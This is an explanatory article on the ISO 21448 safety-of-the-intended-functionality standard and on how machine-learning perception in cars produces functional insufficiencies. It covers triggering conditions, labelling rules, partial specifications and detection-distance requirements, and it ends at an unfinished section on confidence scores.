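# Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in machine-learning perception

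## Hazards in a system with no fault

An automated emergency braking system slows or stops a car when its sensors detect an obstacle ahead and the driver does not react in time. On a highway, such a system can mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake hard, forcing the traffic behind to react, even though nothing in the car has broken. The sensors deliver clean data, and the computer runs its program as the engineers wrote it. This example comes from ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on such hazards in road vehicles (ISO, 2022). The standard covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These insufficiencies are gaps in what the engineers specified or limits in what the technology can do.

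The standard applies to functions that need an accurate picture of their surroundings, chiefly emergency braking and driving automation from Level 1 (simple driver assistance) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). ISO notes that the standard's concerns apply particularly to functions that use machine learning, as perception software commonly does. A learned detector is a neural network trained on camera images or laser scans in which people have marked the objects. For each new image or scan, it outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class label such as "vehicle" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Downstream software keeps the boxes whose score passes a threshold. If a sign looks enough like the back of a lorry, the detector can label it "vehicle" with a score of 0.83 even though every circuit and line of code works as designed.

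### From triggering condition to harm

ISO breaks an event like the braking into a chain of causes. The chain starts with a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off the unwanted reaction. (ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that link them.) In the braking case, the triggering condition is whatever circumstance makes the system misread the sign, not the sign itself. ISO's example doesn't specify that circumstance, but it might be a bend in the road that puts a sign on the outside of the curve straight ahead of the car for a second or two.

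The triggering condition activates a *functional insufficiency*. This can be an *insufficiency of specification*: nobody wrote a certain uncommon road sign into the requirements, say, and so the system cannot process it properly. Or it can be a *performance insufficiency*, a limit of technical capability such as the short range of a sensor or, in the braking case, the low accuracy of the perception software. (With a learned model the two are hard to tell apart, a difficulty for the next section.)

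An active insufficiency in one element of the system causes an *output insufficiency*, meaning that the element's output is inadequate. Here, the detector puts a box labelled "vehicle" around a sign. The planning software accepts the box and triggers braking. The vehicle as a whole now behaves wrongly, which ISO calls *hazardous behaviour*. The *hazard* is the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates, in this case a strong and unexpected deceleration in fast traffic. Harm occurs only under further conditions, such as a van following closely and its driver failing to brake or swerve in time. ISO counts both the surrounding scenario and the failure to regain control as contributing factors, and reserves the word "source" for the hazard.

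The chance of harm therefore depends on at least two frequencies: how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the car is in a situation where the hazard can hurt someone. Multiplying them as if they were independent can give a badly wrong result. As Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the standard says that a developer who argues that the risk is small because exposure is low must account for the statistical dependence between the two. In the example above, they are dependent because a bend that puts the sign in front of the car also reduces how far the driver behind can see.

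The architecture determines whether one weak element can cause the braking by itself. If the camera's detector alone can order the brakes on, its confusion of signs with vehicles is a *single-point functional insufficiency*, one that leads directly to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. If a radar must also confirm the obstacle, the detector's error becomes hazardous only together with an insufficiency of the radar, such as a tendency to report the strong echo of a metal sign as an obstacle in the lane. ISO calls this a *multiple-point functional insufficiency*. The radar helps less if the same sign can cause both errors.

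Under ISO's definitions, an insufficiency counts as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse, and a condition counts as a triggering condition only if it sets off such a reaction. Until somebody has established that effect, ISO calls either one "potential". Most of the entries an analyst writes down at the start of a project are therefore only potential insufficiencies and conditions.

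Everything in the chain also depends on the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor its companion standard on faults defines, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). The reader can infer that it means vehicle behaviour that can lead to harm. The developer has to decide how hard the car must brake before the behaviour becomes hazardous. ISO allows for this by listing such physical parameters among the possible forms of an acceptance criterion, the statement of what level of risk is tolerable.

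*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) reproduces a shorter definition, in which a triggering condition is a condition external to the vehicle. This definition covers rain and road signs but fits less well with the standard, where a scene can include the vehicle's own tyre pressure and the driver can supply the trigger.

### Misuse by drivers and passengers

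ISO distinguishes two kinds of misuse. *Direct misuse* can cause the system's hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver might switch on a highway function in a city, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. Because the misuse helped cause the error, ISO treats foreseeable direct misuse as a potential triggering condition. *Indirect misuse* doesn't change the system's behaviour but makes the consequences worse. The standard example is a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free highway assistant at Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but a person has to watch the road. If the car misjudges its lane, the sleeping driver can't correct it. Unbuckling in a moving self-driving car is also indirect misuse, since it can only make a crash more severe.

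Indirect misuse usually involves two insufficiencies at once. ISO describes a Level 2 car with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. For harm to occur, the driver must be inattentive, one condition must prevent the camera from detecting this in time, and another must cause the car to follow a wrong path. Analyzing the road-facing sensors alone would reveal only the last of these.

The standard does not cover deliberate trickery. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft that preceded the final text, calls this feature abuse and gives the example of a driver who attaches a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands.

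### The boundary with faults and attacks

The companion standard is ISO 26262, a series on *functional safety*, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers faults such as a flipped bit in a memory chip or a programming error that makes the brakes respond late. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe and covers deviations from it, while ISO 21448 covers whether the intended function is safe in the first place.

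The introduction to ISO 21448 acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as *systematic faults*, meaning faults that the development process builds into every copy of a product, as opposed to random failures of individual parts. A detector that confuses signs with lorries in every car of a model line looks very much like one. ISO justifies treating insufficiencies separately on the grounds that the measures against them are specific to ISO 21448 and complement those of ISO 26262. This is a sensible way to divide the work, though it leaves open whether insufficiencies and faults differ in kind. If the requirements permit the detector a certain rate of false alarms and it stays within that rate, an engineer searching for deviations from the requirements will not find any.

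Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, work through a case that falls between the two analyses if a company runs only one of them. ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. The worst combinations receive the strictest integrity level, and the mildest receive the label "quality management", which carries no special safety requirements. The authors, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, consider a Level 2 function for hands-off driving. Its perception software wrongly concludes that the car is inside the *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions under which the function is meant to work, and the driver lets go of the wheel. Their ISO 26262 analysis of unintended activation gives "quality management", since the driver remains responsible. Their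 SOTIF analysis finds that the resulting injuries could be severe and that control is not assured, and ISO 21448 then calls for an evaluation of the remaining risk whatever the other rating was. The case is a desk exercise: Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion and do not measure it. That is enough for their point that a mild rating under ISO 26262 cannot excuse a component from SOTIF analysis. (For the learned components themselves there is now a further specification, ISO/PAS 8800.)

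Attacks fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434 on vehicle cybersecurity, because the standards divide hazards by cause. An intruder who feeds a false obstacle into the braking system produces the same deceleration as the misread sign, and the 2021 draft acknowledged that security risks can lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 also excludes harm that comes directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser scanner, and functions like airbags for which well-trusted methods already exist.

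Some hazards combine a hardware fault with an ordinary environmental condition. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) includes in its taxonomy a camera lens with a small crack that lets in moisture. Condensation forms, and the crack and droplets together scatter light, causing severe image distortion that keeps changing. The paper assigns the cracked lens to ISO 26262 as a hardware fault and the moisture in the air to ISO 21448 as an environmental condition. The combination needs both standards. It can be missed if the ISO 26262 analysis considers the crack only in dry air, where it may seem minor, and the ISO 21448 analysis of humid weather assumes an intact lens.

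Possenti and colleagues also warn that the symptoms of such combinations can resemble natural variation in the scene, so fault detectors tuned to single faults miss them. They made their list by combining known single faults on paper, and the list does not show how often the cracked and foggy lens occurs on the road. Under the definitions in ISO 21448, a scene may include failures of parts of the system, so an analyst can include the crack in a SOTIF scenario even though the standard does not govern the crack itself.

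### The four scenario areas

ISO sorts the scenarios relevant to a function by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Scenarios in which the braking system misreads signs on bends lie in area 3 until someone notices the problem. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) counts nine normative clauses in the standard. The work they prescribe is largely to move scenarios out of area 3 and then deal with them. Clauses 5 and 6 prepare for this with a specification, a list of hazards and the acceptance criteria. Clause 7 requires a systematic analysis of potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If an engineer thinks of the sign on the bend during this analysis, that scenario moves from area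 3 to area 2 before any test drive.

Clause 8 covers modifications. The developer can improve the system, restrict where it operates or arrange for it to hand control to the driver. If the change works, the scenario moves into area 1. But a change can also create a new hazardous scenario. For example, a rule that tells the system to ignore stationary objects would stop the false alarm for the sign, but it might also make the car ignore a broken-down lorry. The last step in the clause is therefore to feed the modification back into the specification and resume the analysis from there.

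The developer plans the tests under clause 9 and carries them out on known scenarios under clause 10, first for sensing, planning and actuation separately and then for the integrated system. Reichenbächer and colleagues interpret the clause as allowing known hazardous scenarios to remain in area 2 if their probability complies with the *validation targets*. These are the values that testing must reach to support the claim that the acceptance criterion is met.

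Clause 11 covers the search for hazardous scenarios that the analysis overlooked. Testers look for them by varying scenario parameters, systematically or at random, and by driving on real roads. Each one they find moves to area 2. The tests must also support a statistical claim about the scenarios still undiscovered (a later section discusses how strong such a claim can be). After the release decision under clause 12, clause 13 requires field monitoring, because customers will meet conditions that the testers did not, and because traffic rules and surroundings change. For example, a new road sign design can create an initially unknown hazard in places where a function used to be safe.

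The diagram is easy to misread because, in the 2022 text, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios and not the risk they pose, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which discusses the standard's predecessor, describes the aim as increasing the proportion of safe scenarios and reducing that of unsafe ones. But removing a hundred freak situations from area 3 may improve safety less than removing one that occurs on every wet evening. The areas are also hard to measure. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but provides no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability of occurrence. The four areas are useful for thinking about the purpose of testing, but they don't provide a figure for a project team to report.

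### The editions of the standard

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was a 54-page publicly available specification, a lighter type of document than a full standard. ISO intended it for emergency braking and Level 1 and 2 driver assistance, and warned that higher levels might need additional measures. It used the term "triggering events", which later became "triggering conditions" in the full standard. That standard, published in June 2022, is 181 pages long. It extended the scope to all levels of automation, revised the definitions to clarify how an insufficiency leads to harm, and added the clause on operation after release.

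A second edition of ISO 21448 is under way. DIN's *Road vehicles* dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025. As of 3 July 2026, the latest catalogue entry for the new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* places it at stage 20.20, the beginning of work on a working draft. The entry repeats the scope of the 2022 edition unchanged, so it doesn't indicate what the committee plans to change. The 2022 text still applies for now. ISO 21448 takes many of its terms from the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which is also being revised and had a working draft by March 2026. The committee could therefore change the boundary between faults and insufficiencies in either standard.

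## Specifying what perception must recognise

ISO's examples of the two kinds of functional insufficiency, the unspecified road sign and the short-range sensor, are easy to tell apart. The two kinds are also fairly easy to distinguish in hand-written code, because an engineer can compare the code with the requirements. With a detector that learns from examples, the engineer has much less to compare. The requirements may contain little more than "detect pedestrians", and what the detector treats as a pedestrian depends on which images the company collected and what the annotators, who draw and label the boxes, marked in them.

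The data and the labelling rules therefore partly serve as a specification. The definitions in ISO 21448 allow this reading. Under the standard, insufficiencies of specification include gaps in requirements that engineers derive later, for example from a safety analysis, even if their company would not call those requirements "the specification". A labelling guide that nobody extended to electric scooters seems to fit this definition.

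A training set makes a poor specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set is a finite list that may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the list tends to have the fewest examples of the cases that matter most. Training also doesn't check the model against the requirement, because it fits the model to the same examples that stand in for that requirement. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, conclude that no test can fully verify perception if only a training set defines what it should do.

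### How companies write labelling rules

If labelling rules are part of the specification, it matters how companies write them. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. The companies ranged from a car maker to suppliers of sensors, software and annotation. Many of the companies keep their guidelines under version control and refine them with feedback from annotators. But one researcher at a supplier said annotation requirements are mostly defined ad hoc and evolve as the data comes in.

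Interviewees reported uncertainty over even basic questions, such as whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. If some annotators include construction workers and others don't, the detector learns from contradictory examples, without any engineer having decided the matter. An instruction to mark "only visible parts" of an object also leads different annotators to draw different boxes. When a team adds a new property halfway through a project, it has to send finished batches back for correction, and any batch it overlooks still follows the old rule. A data scientist told Saeeda and colleagues that guidelines can't be both concise and complete, and that repairing annotation errors caused by tight budgets had cost three times as much as labelling properly from the start.

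A companion paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), sorts the errors that interviewees described into 18 types. One is the omission of unforeseen scenarios. A verification expert at the car maker explained that nobody can write explicit guidelines for scenarios that are unknown. So labelling rules, like any other specification, are weak on area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. The taxonomy leaves out error types that came up three times or fewer, which makes it a better guide to common complaints than to rare and dangerous mistakes. The two papers appear to draw on the same group of interviewees, so they should count as one body of evidence. Neither measures how many missed pedestrians result from an unclear labelling rule.

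An earlier group interviewed 19 experts at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022 about how requirements on a driving function relate to requirements on data and annotation. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) report on these interviews. Three years later, people in the industry still described that relation as unsettled, but the samples from the two periods differ, so they don't show a trend.

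### Diagnosing a missed pedestrian

When a detector fails to put a box around a person, the output looks the same whatever the reason. To find the reason, an analyst can ask which change would have prevented the miss.

Suppose the person was riding an electric scooter, and the requirements listed pedestrians, cyclists, cars and lorries but not scooter riders. (One interviewee mentioned this uncertainty about people on scooters.) The annotators then left many riders without a box. Detectors are usually trained to treat anything without a box as background, so the detector learns to ignore scooter riders. This is an insufficiency of specification. Adding more images labelled under the same rules would make it worse. The remedy is to decide how to classify scooter riders and relabel the data.

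Suppose instead that the person was in a wheelchair. The requirements named wheelchair users, and the labelling guide explained how to mark them, but hardly any appeared in the images, so the company has to collect more data. Classifying the cause is harder. ISO's example of low perception accuracy would make this a performance insufficiency. But if nobody had written down how many wheelchair users the data must contain, and in what light and at what distances, a derived requirement was also missing, which makes this an insufficiency of specification as well. An analyst who has to choose one category will probably choose according to which documents the company happens to keep, so recording both causes is more useful.

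In a third case, the person was an ordinary adult on foot, a type of pedestrian common in the training data, but stood so far away that they covered only a few pixels. Neither a new rule nor more training images will restore detail that the camera didn't capture. This is a clear example of what ISO calls a performance insufficiency, and the developer needs a better sensor or a lower speed.

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) analyse a case in which a car drives down a city street past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian hidden from the detector between two of them is about to step out. The hazardous behaviour is that the car stays in its lane at a speed from which it can't stop in time. Nolte and colleagues trace this to the car's inability to predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. They trace that inability to the specification, in which the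 developers never described *occluded areas*, places where an obstacle blocks the view and a person may be standing. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in such an area.

Their remedy starts at the vehicle level, where the developers add occluded areas to the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to respond to road users who may be hidden there. The training set must therefore contain labelled occluded areas. The case is hypothetical, and nobody trained a detector for it, but it shows that detecting every visible pedestrian would not have prevented the collision. Nolte and colleagues also stress that the gap would exist in a hand-written program, which is a reason not to blame machine learning for every gap in a specification.

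### Why "pedestrian" and "drivable space" resist definition

A natural response to these gaps is to define the classes properly, as Salay and Czarnecki try to do for "pedestrian". Their sufficient condition is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, connected in the right way and standing up, is very likely a pedestrian. This leaves out people in wheelchairs, people with a missing arm and anyone whose head is behind a lamp post. Their necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. A tall parent carrying a child on their shoulders can exceed this height.

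Other cases show that shape is not an adequate criterion for recognising people. A person in a dinosaur costume is as easy to injure as anyone else, despite lacking a human outline. A life-size poster of a person at a bus stop has that outline but can't be injured. A reflection in a shop window shows a real pedestrian, but in a place where nobody is standing. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a cyclist but moves like someone on foot. (A pedestrian with a bicycle died in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which a later section examines.) The planning software needs information about whether something is a person, where it is and how it may move, and a list of body parts can't settle these questions.

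Writing the definition in formal logic doesn't help much either. The sufficient condition becomes a formula about legs, arms, a torso and a head, but someone still has to define "leg" for an array of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*, because the formula defines one concept that is hard to specify by using four others that are also hard to specify.

"Drivable space", the area of ground that the car can safely drive over, is arguably even harder to specify, because it depends on the car and the circumstances as well as on the object. A car can safely mount a kerb at walking pace but not at 50 km/h, though mounting it may be the best option if the alternative is hitting a child. A plastic bag and a brick can have the same size and colour. A flooded road looks flat and smooth whether the water is 5 or 50 centimetres deep. People looking at a photograph can usually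 agree on who is a pedestrian even though they can't define the word, but they may have no basis for agreeing on whether the flooded road is drivable. An annotator who has to label it is guessing, because the photograph doesn't show the depth. Hoss and colleagues leave drivable space outside the main focus of their review, which concentrates on other road users.

### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the methods that ISO 26262 recommends for checking software, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. If there is no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply, even if engineers can understand how the model works internally. If there is a specification but the model is opaque, as neural networks usually are, only about a quarter of the verification methods still apply, but nearly all of the testing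 methods do.

They therefore propose that developers write the strongest *partial specification* they can. A partial specification is a formal constraint that every input and its output must satisfy, but it may permit several outputs for a valid input, whereas a complete specification permits exactly one. If F is the detector and I an input, one common form requires the pair (I, F(I)) to meet a postcondition whenever I meets a precondition.

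The two conditions for pedestrians fit this form. Another useful constraint is an *invariant*, which requires that a change g to the input not affect the output, so that F(g(I)) = F(I). For example, adding snow to a picture should not change how a pedestrian is classified. Developers can also use statistical knowledge, such as the distribution of people's heights, to notice when a whole data set looks wrong, or they can use context, such as the fact that a figure inside a shop window is probably a mannequin.

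Engineers can search the data for labels that violate such constraints, build the constraints into the training objective, test the finished model against them and monitor the outputs for violations while the car is driving. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using the height rule as a fallback, so that when the learned detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car still treats the object as a pedestrian if it is under 8 feet tall.

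These constraints are weak, however, and can conflict. A classifier that called every litter bin a pedestrian would satisfy both the body-part and height conditions. One example of an invariant in the same report is that moving a pedestrian elsewhere in the image should not change the classification, but if the pedestrian is moved into a shop window, the rule about mannequins requires a different answer. Salay and Czarnecki therefore pair the partial specification with requirements on the data set, which must cover the range of possible inputs and contain more examples of situations where an error would be more dangerous.

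Engineers use machine learning because they can't write a full specification of the function; if they could, they could program it directly. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, accept this objection to specifying perception but insist that safety-critical components still need requirements that a machine can check. Salay and Czarnecki turn the objection into a rule that the developer must first assess whether a programmed component could acceptably meet the safety requirement, and must not use machine learning if it could. A programmed component could not acceptably meet the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but in their view it could meet "detect obstacles within 10 metres" using lidar, radar and conventional signal processing. The obstacle requirement is also stronger, because anything that detects all obstacles detects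 all pedestrians.

This reply is good, but it does not help when the car must choose between two obstacles, as Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge, or predict who will step off the kerb. Detecting every obstacle also means reacting to steam and plastic bags, which causes the unnecessary braking described in the previous section. And a complete specification doesn't always yield a good program. The rules of chess define a win exactly, yet the strongest chess programs rely on learned evaluations of positions. The objection seems to rest on confusing two uses of a specification, as a procedure for computing an answer and as a test of an existing answer. Many such tests can still be specified for perception, even though the procedure can't.

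### Requirements pegged to human sight

Hu and colleagues base one such test on human performance. If people can still recognise a car in an image altered by frost or blur, the software should too. To check this, they need a measure of how much an image has changed and a threshold up to which people can still recognise what it shows.

Hu and colleagues' measure, Δv, is based on *Visual Information Fidelity*, an image-quality score that equals 1 when an altered image is as good as the original. For visible damage, Δv is 1 minus that score. For changes that people can't see or that improve the image, Δv is 0. They used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to help select eight alterations from 50 in common software libraries: changes to the colour channels, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise.

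About 2,000 people on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". A mask of visual noise followed each photograph. For each alteration, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers grouped the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find the value at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. This threshold was 0.84 for frost on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, and 0.48 for colour jitter.

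This gives two requirements. *Correctness-preservation* requires a model to be at least as accurate on images altered up to the threshold as on the originals. *Prediction-preservation* requires its answers to stay the same as often as they do under minimal alteration, which a tester can check without labels. Hu and colleagues applied both to 13 image classifiers, and none met them with 95% confidence.

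That result sounds worse than it is, at least for the ImageNet models. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61. A model passes only if its estimated loss is zero or less after the tester adds a margin for uncertainty, so a model that exactly met the requirement would nearly always fail. Some losses were large on CIFAR-10, a collection of small, coarse images. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated. Testing the second requirement also revealed a problem that was not visible in the accuracy results. Among seven models tested with JPEG compression, one ranked second for preserving accuracy but last for preserving its answers.

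The thresholds don't transfer between image collections (for frost on CIFAR-10 the threshold was 0.61), and recognising a car in a still photograph is far simpler than locating pedestrians from a moving vehicle. A deeper limitation is that correctness-preservation compares a model with itself. In Hu and colleagues' illustration of the definition, a model passes although it recognises only a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones. A detector that misses wheelchair users in both clear weather and frost could also pass. The method also sets no requirement for conditions in which people fail too, such as dense fog, although a car may well have to drive in them.

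### From stopping distance to a detection requirement

The distance at which a car must detect a pedestrian follows from the vehicle's motion, not from human sight. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second. If the system takes 0.5 seconds to react, the car travels 6.9 metres before the brakes act. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 16.1 metres (v²/2a). The detector must therefore report a pedestrian in the car's path stably before the car is about 23 metres away. If the planning software trusts a detection only after five consecutive frames, at ten frames per second, and the 0.5 seconds don't include this wait, the first detection must come about 7 metres earlier.

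The required detection distance changes quickly with the conditions. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it rises from 23 metres to 31, and the rain may also shorten the camera's range. At 130 km/h on a dry road, it is 127 metres. A camera that reliably detects people up to 100 metres away is therefore adequate in town but not on a motorway. In Nolte and colleagues' example of the hidden pedestrian, if someone could step out 10 metres ahead, a car with the same brakes and reaction time must already be travelling at no more than about 30 km/h to stop in time.

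"Stably" also needs a definition. Hoss and colleagues distinguish errors of existence (the detector misses a road user), state (it reports the wrong speed, for instance) and classification (it takes a pedestrian for a cyclist). A requirement has to limit all three, because placing a road user in the wrong lane can be as harmful as missing it.

Several groups have tried to connect vehicle safety requirements to perception requirements systematically. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, offer a template for the argument that connects safety requirements on the whole vehicle with performance requirements on its perception. *Safe AI* (2022) proposes calculating the perception requirement from the control software and a safety property. Engineers work out the *weakest precondition*, the loosest condition on the perception output that still guarantees the property. In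 the braking example, an error in the reported distance would be acceptable as long as the car still begins to react by 23 metres. The paper presents the method as an initial idea that needs testing on real systems.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a related device, the *perception contract*, because learned modules come without specifications. The contract assigns to each true state of the vehicle a set of outputs that the perception module may produce. Engineers can then prove, for instance, that the car stays in its lane as long as the outputs remain within those sets. They can check whether the real module meets the contract only on recorded data, so the proof is no stronger than the sample of conditions in that data.

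The requirement should therefore include the operating conditions. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) write requirements as a performance demand plus a bounded set of operating conditions. In their example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct position, under every condition in a given table. They build such tables by combining camera problems like scratches, misalignment and low light, then removing impossible combinations. Their five tables have 252 rows in total. But each table covers only one family of problems, so none covers a scratched lens at night, which involves two. Crossing all five tables would produce about 80 million rows. They leave the choice of the most critical rows to future work, and the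 paper proposes the approach without an experiment.

A requirement also has to state what its error rate counts. According to Hoss and colleagues, the draft they reviewed of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for at least the rates of false negatives (objects the detector misses) and false positives (detections where there is no object). Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car gets five frames before it must brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all five would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But five frames taken within half a second show nearly the same scene. A pedestrian who is hard to see in the first frame, because they wear dark clothes against a dark hedge, is likely to be hard to see in the fifth, so the actual chance can be much higher.

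Suppose that 5% of pedestrians appear under a persistent triggering condition in which the detector misses them in 90% of frames, and that it misses everyone else in about 5.8%. The average over all frames is still 10%, but the chance of five misses in a row is now 0.05 × 0.9⁵, or about 3%. That is 1 in 34, compared with 1 in 100,000 if misses were independent. In the extreme case, where the detector always misses one pedestrian in ten and never misses the others, the chance is 10%. All three detectors would meet a requirement of "at most 10% missed per frame". To tell them apart, the developer has to set the limit per encounter with a pedestrian, separately for each known triggering condition.

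## How deep networks create performance insufficiencies

When a detector misses the same pedestrian for five frames in a row, the cause is often a weakness already in the network before the drive. Learned detectors are commonly *deep neural networks*, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numerical weights in those layers until the outputs match the labels as well as possible on average. Engineers can't identify a network's weak points by inspecting these weights, but they can list the ways such weaknesses arise.

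*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine *safety concerns*, which are underlying problems that either cause a functional insufficiency or make the network's safety hard to judge. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) expands the list to fourteen. Both groups worked at the car-parts supplier Bosch.

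| 2020 list | 2023 list |
|---|---|
| Data a poor approximation of the real world | Four concerns: the ODD is hard to specify; the data cover it insufficiently; the data are biased; the data come from a different domain |
| Change in the data over time | Same |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Same |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Same |
| Unreliable confidence | Extended to the difficulty of measuring uncertainty in general |
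| Brittleness | Same |
| Poor separation of training and test data | Same |
| Dependence on label quality | Same |
| Metrics that neglect safety | Extended to performance evaluation in general |
| (none) | Side effects of choices made while building the model |
| (none) | Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation |

The first new entry covers decisions such as the choice of *loss function*, the formula that scores errors during training. A standard loss function penalises calling a person "road" no more than calling a bus "truck". The second includes the fact that two networks can perform equally well by their loss functions and still have quite different weaknesses. Abrecht and colleagues also left out the earlier paper's ten countermeasures, because countermeasures depend on the particular system, while the concerns carry over between projects.

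The newer paper defines every concern as a source of functional insufficiencies. This definition fits brittleness, but it is a poor fit for inadequate separation of training and test data, which mainly distorts the developer's estimate of the detector's performance rather than the detector itself. The 2020 definition covers both problems. Both lists are based on engineers' experience, and neither paper measures how many missed pedestrians each concern accounts for.

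### Training data and the road

Training normally gives every example the same weight. If one in 1,000 pedestrians in the data uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of its average detection rate, so training does little to correct the weakness. A mismatch between the training images and those the network receives in use can also come from the vehicle itself, for example when another variant of the vehicle has its camera mounted at a slightly different angle.

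Willers and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. The developer first lists the factors that matter, such as weather, road types, objects and tolerances in how the camera is mounted, and checks how often each occurs in the data. This list uses human categories, but the detector responds to pixels, and nobody can list every relevant pattern of pixels. The developer therefore also analyses the raw images for variation that the list missed, for example with a second network that compresses each image into a few numbers. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding data for one rare group may affect performance on others.

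If a developer adds many rare and dangerous situations to the test set, the average score no longer estimates how the detector will perform on the road, because that estimate requires test images drawn at random from the same conditions. The developer therefore needs a random test set for the estimate and another for difficult cases. Even then, as Willers and colleagues point out, it is hardly possible to know beforehand which situations are rare for the network.

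Even training data that matched the road perfectly would go out of date as new vehicle models appear, clothing fashions change and sensors age. The usual solution is for cars to collect unfamiliar images and send them to a data centre, where engineers retrain the network, validate it and distribute an update. This works only if the car can detect unfamiliar images. Retraining the network in the car would be quicker, but the car has little computing power for validation and few or no labels to learn from.

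### Failures on ordinary-looking images

*Brittleness* means that a change to the input can greatly change the output even when it preserves the input's meaning. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network detected a person in a picture of a monkey after researchers pasted a guitar onto it, presumably because most guitars in the training photographs appeared with people. In video from a car, brittleness can make the box around a pedestrian appear and vanish between nearly identical frames. Tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, can compensate for a single missed detection, but after several in a row it has little recent data to use.

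One defence is *adversarial training*. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small alteration that most misleads the network, and the network learns from the altered image. The search may not find the worst alteration, and the training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images or robustness to other kinds of damage. Willers and colleagues describe several other defences that looked good but that researchers soon broke. This is a reason to distrust a robustness claim based on one kind of attack.

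Opacity makes such weaknesses hard to find by analysis. An engineer can trace a wrong output of a conventional program back to its cause, but this is harder in a deep network because most intermediate features don't correspond to anything people have a name for. Some tools mark the parts of an image that most influenced an output, which might show, for example, that a detector relied more on the zebra crossing than on the person. But the marks explain only that output and can't be used to predict the next one, and the developer also has to show that the tool itself is trustworthy.

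For these reasons, an analyst can't work out all the triggering conditions from physics. Physics helps predict sensor problems, such as fog lowering contrast or low sun dazzling a camera (the next section covers these effects). People also naturally break a difficult scene down into lighting, the position of objects and the behaviour of the people in it, but a network's failures depend on pixel values. A picture of a monkey and a guitar can be sharp and well lit, so optics would not identify the guitar as a hazard. On the road, the equivalent might be an advertisement behind a pedestrian or the pattern on a coat. Conversely, a network may handle a scene that is new to it without trouble. A list of physical conditions is still worth making, but the analyst has to run the network to look for the rest.

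### What a confidence score of 0.9 is worth

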